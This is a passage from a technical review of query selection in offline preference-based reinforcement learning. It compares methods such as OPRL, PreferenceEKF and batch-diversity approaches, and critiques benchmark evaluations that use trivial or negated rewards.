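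*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot using computed answers that could include "equally good". Queries chosen by ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy drew more "equally good" answers than other queries did, yet led to better policies. This seems to count against the worry about near-ties, but an "equally good" answer does not mean that the models had predicted a tie. If a person gave that answer to pair B, it would be useful because it would show that all four models were overconfident.

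### Searching the dataset

A recording of a million steps contains about 500 billion pairs of segments if segments can start at any step, so OPRL scores only a random sample of them. A fairly small sample is enough to find a good pair, since 300 random pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1%. The same chance of including one from the top 0.01% requires about 30,000 pairs.

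The benefit of a longer search depends on the score. With seven models, disagreement reaches its maximum of about 0.24 when the votes split four to three, so the search can stop at the first pair with that split. Many other pairs will have the same score. Information gain varies continuously, so a longer search can keep finding better pairs.

Two newer methods, both of which learn while the agent is acting, search for pairs differently. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores random pairs for disagreement, from 0 for consensus to 1 for an even split, and asks the person about a pair only if it scores above a fixed threshold. This avoids wasting the person's time when the models agree about every pair in the sample, whereas OPRL would still ask about the best pair available. *UBP2* (2026) ranks candidate pairs across all of the agent's stored experience instead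 of within a sampled batch, so it is less likely to miss a highly informative comparison.

### Too few starting answers

These scores are only as reliable as the models that produce them. OPRL begins with random queries for this reason, but the problem remains after the first few answers. Many different reward functions still fit those answers equally well, so a high score may mean very little.

Shin and colleagues tested how many starting answers are enough on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, using recordings of random behaviour. With 50 starting answers, the policy scored 41.6 when queries were selected by disagreement and 34.2 when they were selected at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble that can estimate disagreement, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward even with random selection. Each score summarises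 only three training runs, so 50 is a rough guide for this task. The random prior networks of Osband and colleagues address the same problem by deliberately making the ensemble members disagree at the start, but they can't reveal what the person wants before the person has answered any queries.

### Queries that repeat each other

Because retraining is slow, many methods choose several queries at once, as OPRL does on HalfCheetah. The simplest approach is to take the highest-scoring queries, but these are often nearly identical. Two 50-step segments that start one step apart in the same recording share 49 steps, so if one of them belongs to a high-scoring pair, the other probably does too. A more thorough search of the dataset finds more of these near-copies.

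*BatchBALD* (2019) points out that taking the top scores adds up individual information gains as if the answers never overlapped. Suppose a batch contains ten copies of pair B. Their scores add up to 7.1 bits, but the ten answers together can provide at most 1 bit because the question only separates two groups of models. Even if the person's errors are independent, the second copy adds just 0.17 bits to the first one's 0.71. Asking one question at a time avoids this overcounting because each answer updates the models before the next choice.

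Choosing queries one at a time is still a shortcut, because the best query now may not begin the best series. Finding the best series is computationally intractable in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that the one-step approach can do nearly as well.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) concludes that a good batch needs queries that are both informative and dissimilar. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, a software library for preference learning, collect several ways to build one. Most start with a shortlist of high-scoring queries and then choose a varied subset:

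- Clustering groups similar queries together and takes the most central query from each group.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is the right size.
- A determinantal point process assigns a probability to every possible batch, with higher probabilities for batches whose queries score well and differ from one another. The method then looks for the most probable batch.

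Bıyık and colleagues report that successive elimination often needs the fewest answers among the simpler methods. The shortlist matters because variety alone is a poor way to choose queries. In the four-legged robot experiments, Lee and colleagues also tried choosing queries only to cover the range of available pairs. This did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, build variety into the acquisition score itself. They use a single model to learn a controller's objective. Their score multiplies the model's uncertainty, which is highest when its prediction is 0.5, by the sum of two distances: the distance from the candidate pair to the most similar pair the person has already judged, and the distance between the two trajectories within the candidate pair. They added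 the second distance because the first alone gave poor results. The prediction for two nearly identical trajectories is always close to 0.5, so the model appears uncertain about them.

This discourages queries about segments that look the same, but it doesn't eliminate near-ties, because two very different segments can be equally good. It also compares candidates only with past queries, so two similar new pairs can still end up in the same batch.

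It is unclear how much redundant queries hurt OPRL's performance. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of HalfCheetah queries per round, choosing queries by disagreement scored 31.1 with five, 41.6 with ten and 32.5 with twenty. Redundancy could explain the drop at twenty, but they think the likely reason is that they had tuned the other training settings for ten.

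## When a good policy shows that the reward was learned

Researchers usually judge a query selection method by how well the final policy scores under the hidden true reward. On some datasets, though, an offline algorithm can produce a high-scoring policy even from a reward that contains no information about the task, so a high score does not prove that the person's answers produced a good reward model. Well-chosen queries, badly chosen queries and no queries may all lead to much the same result on these datasets.

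### Replacing the true reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues checked for this problem before they evaluated OPRL. They trained policies on three versions of each of 17 D4RL datasets: one with the true reward, one with a reward of zero on every transition, and one with every reward replaced by the dataset's average. The last two are trivial rewards because they rate all recorded behaviour equally. Each score below is the average of three AWR training runs. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Flow-merge is a traffic simulation in which vehicles join a highway.

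| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
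| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

On Hopper-medium, training on the average reward produced a slightly better policy than training on the true reward. A reward model that had learned nothing could therefore have matched the true reward there. On Maze2D-medium, the policy trained on the average reward scored 30.5, compared with 134.6 for the true reward, so a policy that scores close to 134.6 must have been trained on a useful reward.

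The last column measures how much is lost without the true reward. Let T be the score with the true reward, and let B and W be the best and worst of the other three scores. Then

degradation = max(T − B, 0) / (T − W) × 100%.

For Maze2D-medium, this is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 89.8 / 104.1 = 86.3%. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets for their main experiments: two mazes, Flow-merge-random, HalfCheetah-random and a task where a robot arm operates objects in a kitchen.

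The threshold is only a rough guide. HalfCheetah-random reaches 20.0% by rounding up from 19.98%, and its percentage is low mainly because the random policy's very poor score makes the denominator large. Without the random policy in the formula, the figure would be 98%. The kitchen task's 25% is hard to verify because the published scores are given to one decimal place and are 0.3 with both the true reward and the zero reward.

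### Copying and early endings

AWR makes it easy to see how a policy can succeed without a reward. It trains the policy to maximise

Σ log π(a | s) · exp((R − V(s)) / α),

where the sum runs over recorded states s and actions a, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking that action, R is the return that followed it in the recording, V(s) is the estimated value of the state, and α is a positive constant. If every reward is zero, every return is zero and so is every value. Each weight becomes exp(0) = 1, which leaves

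Σ log π(a | s).

This is the objective of behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, so the resulting policy is about as good as the behaviour in the dataset. When an expert made the recordings, copying them is enough to score well. On HalfCheetah-expert, the policy trained with zero reward scored 493 and the one trained with the true reward scored 468.

A nonzero constant has the same effect unless some recordings end early. Suppose two Hopper recordings pass through the same state, and the robot falls after 10 more steps in one but continues for 50 in the other. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, the returns are 10 and 50, and the estimated value of the state is about 30. If α is 20, the weights are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the policy imitates the action that led to the longer run about seven times as strongly as the other.

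Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so a constant positive reward already captures much of the task. The scores fit this explanation. On Hopper-random, the average reward scored 129.8, while the zero reward, which can't distinguish long recordings from short ones, scored 29.1. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and the two trivial rewards gave similar results there.

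### Why even a reversed reward can work

Copying can't explain a policy that does far better than the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many such policies when they trained about 16,000 agents, most of them on D4RL and Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The wrong rewards they tried were zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The scores below are for ATAC, an offline algorithm designed to be pessimistic about actions the data do not support. They use D4RL's normalised scale, on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

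| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Copying | True reward | Zero reward | Random numbers | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On Hopper-medium, the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, while the recordings average only 457 steps. This happened even though the negated reward penalises Hopper for staying upright and moving forward, which makes falling early look like the best choice.

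Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains pessimism with a choice between options that the data cover unequally. Suppose one option has an average reward of 0.7 over 1,000 trials and another has 0.9 over two. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows as the number of trials falls. If the penalty is 1/√n for n trials, the estimates become 0.67 and 0.19, so the algorithm chooses the option with more trials.

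Over many steps, this penalty favours policies that stay in familiar states. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Copying actions from the data doesn't produce it, because an action can be common in the data and still lead to a state where the recordings stop. In the Hopper data, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data also keeps the robot upright, whatever reward the algorithm receives.

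They also built a small grid world where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touched the lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful policy from the zero, random and negated rewards, but copying the recordings failed.

Their theorem states when a wrong reward is enough. Apart from technical regularity conditions, it requires three things:

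- The dataset covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic.
- The data have a positive bias.

Li and colleagues define positive bias using a constrained problem, which is to maximise the return under the supplied reward without ever leaving the data. The data are positively biased if, for every wrong reward in a chosen class, every policy that approximately solves this problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward. Under these conditions, the learned policy is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data. The guarantee tightens as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow.

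The result depends largely on the positive bias condition, which comes close to assuming that surviving and succeeding are the same. The theorem adds a proof that a pessimistic algorithm will find the surviving policies without any instruction to do so. Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias, so success alone doesn't show which was responsible.

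They propose estimating the bias by dividing the best possible score by the difference between it and the worst score that any wrong reward produced. With 100 as the best possible score, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 91.5) = 11.8 for Hopper-medium and 100 / (100 − 48.1) = 1.9 for Hopper-medium-replay. The degradation measure of Shin and colleagues has the best uninformed score in its numerator. That suits preference learning better because trivial rewards require no queries, so a method that uses queries should beat the best of them.

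The true reward also helped produce the results with wrong rewards. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings and kept the one whose policies scored best under the true reward, which a person without that reward couldn't do. Before training on wrong rewards, they also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. Removing them doesn't explain the Hopper-medium result, since ATAC still scored 88.1 when they removed the same transitions and kept the true reward.

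How well a policy does with a wrong reward also depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 81.4 with the true reward on medium recordings of a two-legged walking robot, but only 2.0 with a zero reward. ATAC and most of the other algorithms did much better than CQL with wrong rewards on the same robot. A trivial-reward test therefore has to use the same algorithm as the experiment it checks.

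### Which recordings need a reward

When a dataset contains many kinds of behaviour, a policy can stay within the data in many ways, and only the reward distinguishes the good ones. On hopper-medium-replay, which mixes behaviour from several policies, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and 65.7 with zero reward. In Maze2D, staying within the data does not reveal which of the ball's many destinations is the goal. Shin and colleagues conclude that random data and multi-task data are the best settings for testing reward learning. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and warn that diverse data can even hurt when no good reward is available.

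*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found something similar in scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. An offline learner trained on random schedules outperformed learners trained on narrower data, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective.

A dataset of random behaviour can still be insensitive to the reward used in training. In Hopper-random, recordings end when the robot falls. AWR did as well there with the average reward as with the true one, and ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated reward. Removing the falls raised ATAC's true-reward score to 18.8, so they account for part of this gap. On HalfCheetah-random, where no recording ends early, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with zero reward and −5.4 with the negated reward. Before using random recordings to test reward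 learning, researchers should check whether a recording's length indicates how good the behaviour was.

Training opposite behaviours from the same recordings avoids much of this difficulty. Shin and colleagues used one set of random recordings of a pole on a cart to teach both clockwise and anticlockwise spinning. A trivial reward is the same for both tasks, so it would lead to a single policy, which can't spin the pole in both directions.

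### Datasets built to be sensitive to the reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that despite these findings, most papers on offline preference learning had tested their methods on D4RL. They created new datasets on which a policy should not be able to succeed through the survival instinct. These are medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for tasks from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to control.

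Two Meta-World datasets for the same task can differ in how much they test the reward. Li and colleagues found that ATAC and a similar algorithm, trained on wrong rewards, generally did at least as well as copying on their Meta-World data. They had changed the tasks so that an episode ended when the robot succeeded, which marked the successful recordings. In the original version, successes and failures both last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data have no positive bias in general.

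Choi and colleagues found that existing methods could not properly learn many of the new tasks even with 500 or more answers, far more than OPRL's 15. Their method, LiRE, places each new segment in a ranked list by comparing it with segments already there, and outperformed the existing methods on most tasks.

Later work has not always reused these recordings. In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE with LiRE on Meta-World datasets they generated themselves, with 10 answers per task. Their LiRE scores are therefore not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues, even for tasks with the same names.

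### OPRIDE against trivial rewards

Yang and colleagues deliberately made their datasets difficult. Each contains 1,000 trajectories, 50 from a hand-written controller with added noise and 950 from a version that acts at random 80% of the time. On seven tasks, they compared OPRIDE, which selects queries to reduce uncertainty about the best policy, with the three wrong rewards of Li and colleagues. The table also includes the scores they report elsewhere in the paper for OPRL, which selected its queries by disagreement.

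| Task | Zero reward | Random numbers | Negated reward | OPRL, 10 answers | OPRIDE, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
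| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE has the highest score on every task, but the margins differ greatly. On sweep, it beats the zero reward by 49.5 points. On push, it leads by 1.6 points, well within the reported spread of 5.4 points for its own score. The push result is therefore no evidence that OPRIDE learned a useful reward. The soccer result is hardly stronger evidence, since the negated reward scored within 1.4 points of OPRIDE.

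The OPRL column is more surprising, because OPRL scored below the zero reward on six of the seven tasks, including 10.6 against 57.5 on push and 6.8 against 29.0 on sweep. Ten answers chosen by disagreement could be worse than none, since a reward model trained on so few answers can be actively misleading, and the negated reward shows how much a misleading reward can hurt on push. But the scores support that conclusion only if the same algorithm trained both sets of policies.

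According to the paper's main text, the runs with wrong rewards used implicit Q-learning (IQL), the same offline algorithm as OPRIDE. But according to its appendix, they used the official code and settings of Li and colleagues, which cover several algorithms.

The scores suggest that the algorithms differed. IQL weights recorded actions in much the same way as AWR, so a zero reward should also reduce it to copying. In Li and colleagues' Hopper-medium results, for example, IQL scored 53.1 with a zero reward and copying scored 53.3. But in another table, Yang and colleagues report a score of only 1.2 on push in a column labelled behavioural cloning. If that label is right, IQL with a zero reward should have scored close to 1.2 on the same recordings, not 57.5. A more pessimistic algorithm could explain the higher score.

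The gap between 57.5 and 10.6 may therefore reflect the algorithm as well as the reward. To find out, someone would need to train policies on the zero reward and on OPRL's learned reward with the same algorithm, settings and recordings. OPRIDE's lead over the wrong rewards, including its large lead on sweep, may also partly reflect the algorithm. OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where its value estimates are uncertain, which could improve the policy independently of the answers.

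Varying the number of answers within one method avoids this problem. When Yang and colleagues did so on push, OPRIDE scored 50.9 with 10 answers, 76.8 with 20 and 84.0 with 100. The score for 10 answers is lower than both the 59.1 in their main results and the zero reward's 57.5. But the increase from 50.9 to 84.0 is much better evidence that the answers improved the policy than the 1.6-point lead over a zero reward.

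## Whether selected queries beat random ones

To measure whether selecting queries helps, researchers train one reward model on selected queries and another on the same number of random ones, then compare the models or the policies trained with them. Even when a task needs a learned reward, a high-scoring policy isn't enough to show that selection helped, because random queries might have worked as well.

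### Policy scores in the OPRL experiments

Shin and colleagues compared selected queries with random ones on the five D4RL datasets that passed their trivial-reward test. An oracle answered every query. They trained the policies with AWR and averaged each score over three runs. The scores below come after 5 rounds of selection in the smaller maze (Maze2D-umaze), 10 in the larger one (Maze2D-medium) and 15 on HalfCheetah, for totals of 10, 15 and 200 answers including the random starting queries. A score of 100 matches the policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

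| How the queries were chosen | Maze2D-umaze | Maze2D-medium | HalfCheetah-random | Flow-merge-random | Kitchen-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

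Ensemble disagreement beat random selection by about 15 points in each maze and by 17.6 on HalfCheetah, but lost by 21.1 on Flow-merge. It therefore won on four of the five tasks, although Shin and colleagues conclude that it outperformed random queries on all five. Their 2021 paper states the same conclusion in the same words, above the same scores.

Selecting queries by dropout disagreement did worse than selecting them at random in nine of ten comparisons. Drawing more samples from the network is unlikely to fix this. On medium Hopper recordings, increasing the number of passes from 30 to 60 raised the score only from 1,054 to 1,062, although a constant reward did better than either.

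Some of the leads over random selection are smaller than they look. In the kitchen task, the 25-point gap between disagreement and random selection is less than 0.1 on the task's own scale. On HalfCheetah, training with a zero reward scores about 80, so most of the range from 0 to 100 does not depend on the preference answers.

Three runs are also very few. To reduce the influence of extreme runs, Shin and colleagues report a second set of results using the interquartile mean. For three scores sorted from worst (R₁) to best (R₃), this is

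interquartile mean = (0.25 R₁ + R₂ + 0.25 R₃) / 1.5.

By this measure, the lead of disagreement-based selection over random selection falls from 15.3 to 6.7 points in the smaller maze, from 14.8 to 0.8 in the larger maze, and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah. The second set of results omits Flow-merge, where random selection had done better.

With three runs, the interquartile mean lies exactly halfway between the ordinary mean and the median, so we can work out the median run:

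median = 2 × interquartile mean − mean.

| Dataset | Median with random queries | Median with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 100.8 | 98.9 |
| Maze2D-medium | 109.6 | 96.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 102.5 | 89.5 |

The median run was better with random queries on all three datasets. In the larger maze, the three random-query runs had a median of 109.6 but a mean of 71.6, so the worst run must have scored below zero, which is worse than a random policy. Selecting queries by disagreement may therefore have helped in the mazes by avoiding an occasional disastrous set of queries, without improving the typical result. On HalfCheetah, the high average for disagreement depends on a single run that scored at least 162.

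These medians are only suggestive, because the calculation assumes that both sets of results summarise the same runs. That can't be true for the kitchen task, where the calculation gives a negative score even though scores can't be negative.

The best evidence for disagreement in these results is its consistency. Its interquartile mean is higher than random selection's on all 15 datasets that Shin and colleagues list. But seven of those leads are smaller than 1.5 points, and 11 of the datasets had failed the trivial-reward test. Disagreement also beat random selection at every number of HalfCheetah queries they tried, but its lead at the default settings equals only 2.5 points on the scale used above.

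### More accurate rewards, but not always better policies

Policy scores are a noisy way to judge queries, because they also depend on the policy algorithm. A more direct test is to measure how often the reward model predicts the correct preference on pairs of segments held out from training. Shin and colleagues report this accuracy after 5 and 10 rounds, and the figures below are from after 10.

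| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 86.7% | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 68.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Hopper | 92.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 87.3% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| Flow-merge-random | 84.1% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Kitchen | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

Here, selected queries beat random ones on every dataset, with both ways of representing uncertainty. This result supports selecting queries much more strongly than the policy scores do.

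But more accurate reward models did not reliably lead to better policies. On Flow-merge, disagreement raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and lowered the policy score by 21.1 points. In the larger maze, dropout produced the most accurate reward model of the three and the worst policy, which scored 52.6. In the smaller maze, the policy scores differed even though the reward models were almost equally accurate. After 5 rounds, disagreement had a policy score of 93.5 and an accuracy of 81.7%, while random queries had a policy score of 78.2 and an accuracy of 81.8%.

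A reward model can be accurate on test pairs and still produce a poor policy, partly because accuracy gives every pair the same weight, while a policy depends heavily on where the reward is highest. Most pairs from a maze show the ball far from the goal. A model can rank nearly all of them correctly and still put the highest reward in a neighbouring corridor instead of at the goal, and a policy trained on it will go there. Accuracy also ignores the size of the predicted reward differences, which affects the weights that advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives to actions.

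### Changing the policy algorithm

When Shin and colleagues trained policies with CQL instead of AWR, random queries beat ensemble disagreement in both mazes.

| Dataset and algorithm | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze, AWR | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Maze2D-umaze, CQL | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 | 102.3 |
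| Maze2D-medium, AWR | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Maze2D-medium, CQL | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 | 1.6 |

Choosing queries by disagreement scored best in both mazes when the policy was trained with AWR, but worst of any method in the smaller maze when it was trained with CQL. OPRL chooses all its queries before it trains a policy, so the policy algorithm can't have affected which queries it chose.

Shin and colleagues suggest that query selection and policy learning interact in complex ways, and that dropout suits CQL better than ensembles do. Dropout's score of 1.6 in the larger maze is hard to reconcile with the second suggestion. Because each score comes from only three runs, chance could explain much of the reversal. Either way, the AWR results alone don't justify recommending disagreement for use with another algorithm.

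### The six-person study

The pilot study used the larger maze. Shin and colleagues trained reward models on 15 of each participant's 100 answers, chosen either at random or by one of the selection methods. They also pooled all 600 answers and chose 15 from the pool. Scores are on the maze's own scale, where training with the true reward gives 134.6.

| Answers available | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
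|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's 100 (average of six people) | 119.75 | 117.25 | 116.84 | 105.76 | 109.57 |
| All 600 | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 | 106.2 | 106.9 |

Random selection did slightly better than selection by disagreement for individuals, and the two were level on the pooled answers. Random selection was ahead for four of the six people, the two were within 0.01 of each other for the fifth, and disagreement was ahead by 2.6 points for the sixth.

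Random selection also did better here than in the simulated experiment, where its average converts to 109.1 on this scale. None of the six participants' answers to random queries led to a score below 116. This fits the idea that one bad run lowered the simulated average. The participants' answers may also have been more useful than oracle labels, since people can consider where the ball is heading.

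Shin and colleagues attribute the lack of an advantage to the size of the pool. The 15 highest-scoring candidates out of only 100 make up 15% of the pool, so some of them can't be very unusual. In a dataset of a million steps, a method can search for much rarer pairs.

The explanation is plausible, but the pooled result only weakly supports it. Going from 100 to 600 answers raised the score for disagreement by 5.4 points, but it also raised the score for random selection by 2.8, even though random selection doesn't search the pool. The scores for information gain and one of the dropout methods fell. Once a pool contains 15 pairs on which the seven models split four to three, more candidates can't increase the measured disagreement any further.

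### PreferenceEKF

The gains may also be this modest because ensembles and dropout represent uncertainty badly. If so, a better representation should lead to better queries. To test this, Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods.

PreferenceEKF is based on the Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity, such as the position of a vehicle, from a stream of noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantities are the weights of the reward model, and each answer to a query is a measurement. The filter represents the weights with a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the current best estimate of each weight, and its covariance matrix describes how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related.

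The covariance matrix of the weights is too large to use directly. Zhou and Biyik's reward model has two layers of 64 units, so with HalfCheetah's 17 inputs it has 5,377 weights, and the matrix has about 29 million entries. They therefore let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

1. Train the network by gradient descent on 8 starting answers and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
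2. Find the directions in which the snapshots differ, using a standard matrix decomposition. Every allowed set of weights has the form θ = Az + θ\*, where θ\* is the final snapshot, the columns of A are the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Start with a Gaussian distribution over z, centred on zero.
4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a reward model, and use these models to score the query pool by information gain.
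5. Ask about the highest-scoring pair, update the distribution over z, and return to step 4.

The update in step 5 needs only the newest answer. Write μ and Σ for the current mean and covariance, P for the predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment, and y for the answer (1 or 0). Let H be the slope of P with respect to z, and let V be a constant that allows for mistaken answers. Then

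K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V),

new mean = μ + K(y − P),

new covariance = Σ − KHΣ.

K determines how far an answer moves the estimate. It is large when the estimate is uncertain and small when answers are unreliable. Suppose z is a single number, the difference in partial return, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment is then 0.5, and its slope is 0.25. With V = 0.07, the value Zhou and Biyik use, K is 0.25 / (0.0625 + 0.07) = 1.89. If the person prefers the first segment, the mean rises to 0.94, the variance falls to 0.53, and the predicted chance of the same answer rises to 0.72.

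These formulas approximate the logistic curve as a straight line near the current estimate, which makes the method an extended Kalman filter (the "EKF" in its name). To reduce the error, Zhou and Biyik repeat the approximation five times for each answer.

The filter is fast because it never retrains on old answers. A run took 12.1 minutes with selected queries and 9.9 minutes with random ones, about a fifth as long as a run with an ensemble of five networks. That speed could have helped in the pilot study, where retraining between questions was too slow.

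### Which methods gained from selection

Zhou and Biyik ran the comparison on 12 D4RL tasks with 12 runs each, whereas the OPRL scores came from only three runs. Each method received the 8 starting answers and then chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. A program generated the answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong.

Each reward model's score is its log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out pairs, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the actual answers. Each method's score is the average of these over the whole series of queries, so a method that learns faster scores better. The p-value in the table estimates how often chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one observed.

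| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Selected minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around one trained network, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Many plausible versions of the network's final layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
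| PreferenceEKF | A Gaussian over 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | One network with random units switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting queries by information gain clearly helped the ensemble and gave smaller but reliable gains to two other methods. It did not help dropout, which agrees with the OPRL results. For PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik conclude that selected queries did no better than random ones.

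PreferenceEKF still had the best reward models overall, tied with last-layer sampling. With selected queries, its average was 0.05 higher than the ensemble's. Selection added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so with random queries it must still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with selected queries. Replacing the ensemble therefore improved the reward model more than selecting the ensemble's queries did. The ensemble may have gained so much from selection because it learned poorly from answers to random queries and so had more room to improve.

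Whether selection helped also depended on the acquisition score. Information gain was the only score for which selected queries roughly matched or beat random ones with every method. Selecting by disagreement or predictive entropy did not help either of the two best methods. Disagreement made PreferenceEKF much worse on two tasks, the largest maze and the one using recordings of a person twirling a pen with a simulated hand.

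Shin and colleagues had found that disagreement was the better score, but their oracle labels contained no mistakes. We would expect this difference if asking about near-ties is wasteful only when the judge makes mistakes, but the two studies also used different networks, tasks and policy algorithms.

Zhou and Biyik also trained the five methods on preferences that earlier researchers had collected from people online. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with selected queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences, while PreferenceEKF assumes a single consistent judge. Selection showed no clear benefit with human answers in either this test or the pilot study.

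The ensemble's gain with 150,000 candidates is consistent with the explanation that selection needs a large pool. But PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing with the same pool, so a large pool is evidently not enough by itself.

### Why the policies came out alike

Zhou and Biyik tested whether the better reward models led to better behaviour by labelling each dataset with the learned rewards and training policies with IQL, using five runs per task. Whether selected or random queries were used, the policies from all five methods performed similarly on average over the 12 tasks, and did as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse.

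Part of the explanation is that changing the scale of the rewards changes the log-likelihood but not the best policy. Suppose one segment's true partial return is 1 higher than another's, so a person prefers it 73% of the time. A model that halves every reward predicts 62%. Its log-likelihood is worse, but it ranks all policies in the same order. Zhou and Biyik also normalised the learned rewards before training the policies, which removes most differences in scale.

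A policy may also need only a rough reward, especially when it has to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Several of the 12 tasks use recordings from trained running and hopping robots, where even a constant reward can work well. This can't be the whole explanation, because on most tasks the policy trained on the true reward scored highest and the one trained on a zero reward scored lowest. But averaging over all 12 tasks could hide a benefit in the few where the reward matters most.

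Zhou and Biyik do not claim that their method produces better policies, and they cite earlier work that found the same weak link between a reward model's fit and a policy's performance. A gain in log-likelihood is therefore not enough reason to select queries if the goal is a good policy. Selection could still be worthwhile if it reached the same policy with fewer answers, but experiments with a fixed number of answers don't measure that.

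### A case where selection saved answers

El Hasnaouy and colleagues measured whether selected queries beat random ones for a controller that brings three masses connected by springs to rest. A program answered the queries in place of a person, choosing whichever trajectory settled sooner. They started with 20 answered pairs and selected 20 more from a pool of 280, using the score that multiplies uncertainty by variety.

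The resulting controller outperformed one trained on 20 random additions and matched one trained on the entire pool, which required 300 answers. In tests from 200 starting positions, the simulated judge preferred the controller trained on 40 answers to the one trained on 300 in 101 cases. The 40-answer controller settled in 8.48 steps on average, compared with 8.86 for the other, and its slowest case took 13 steps, compared with 17.

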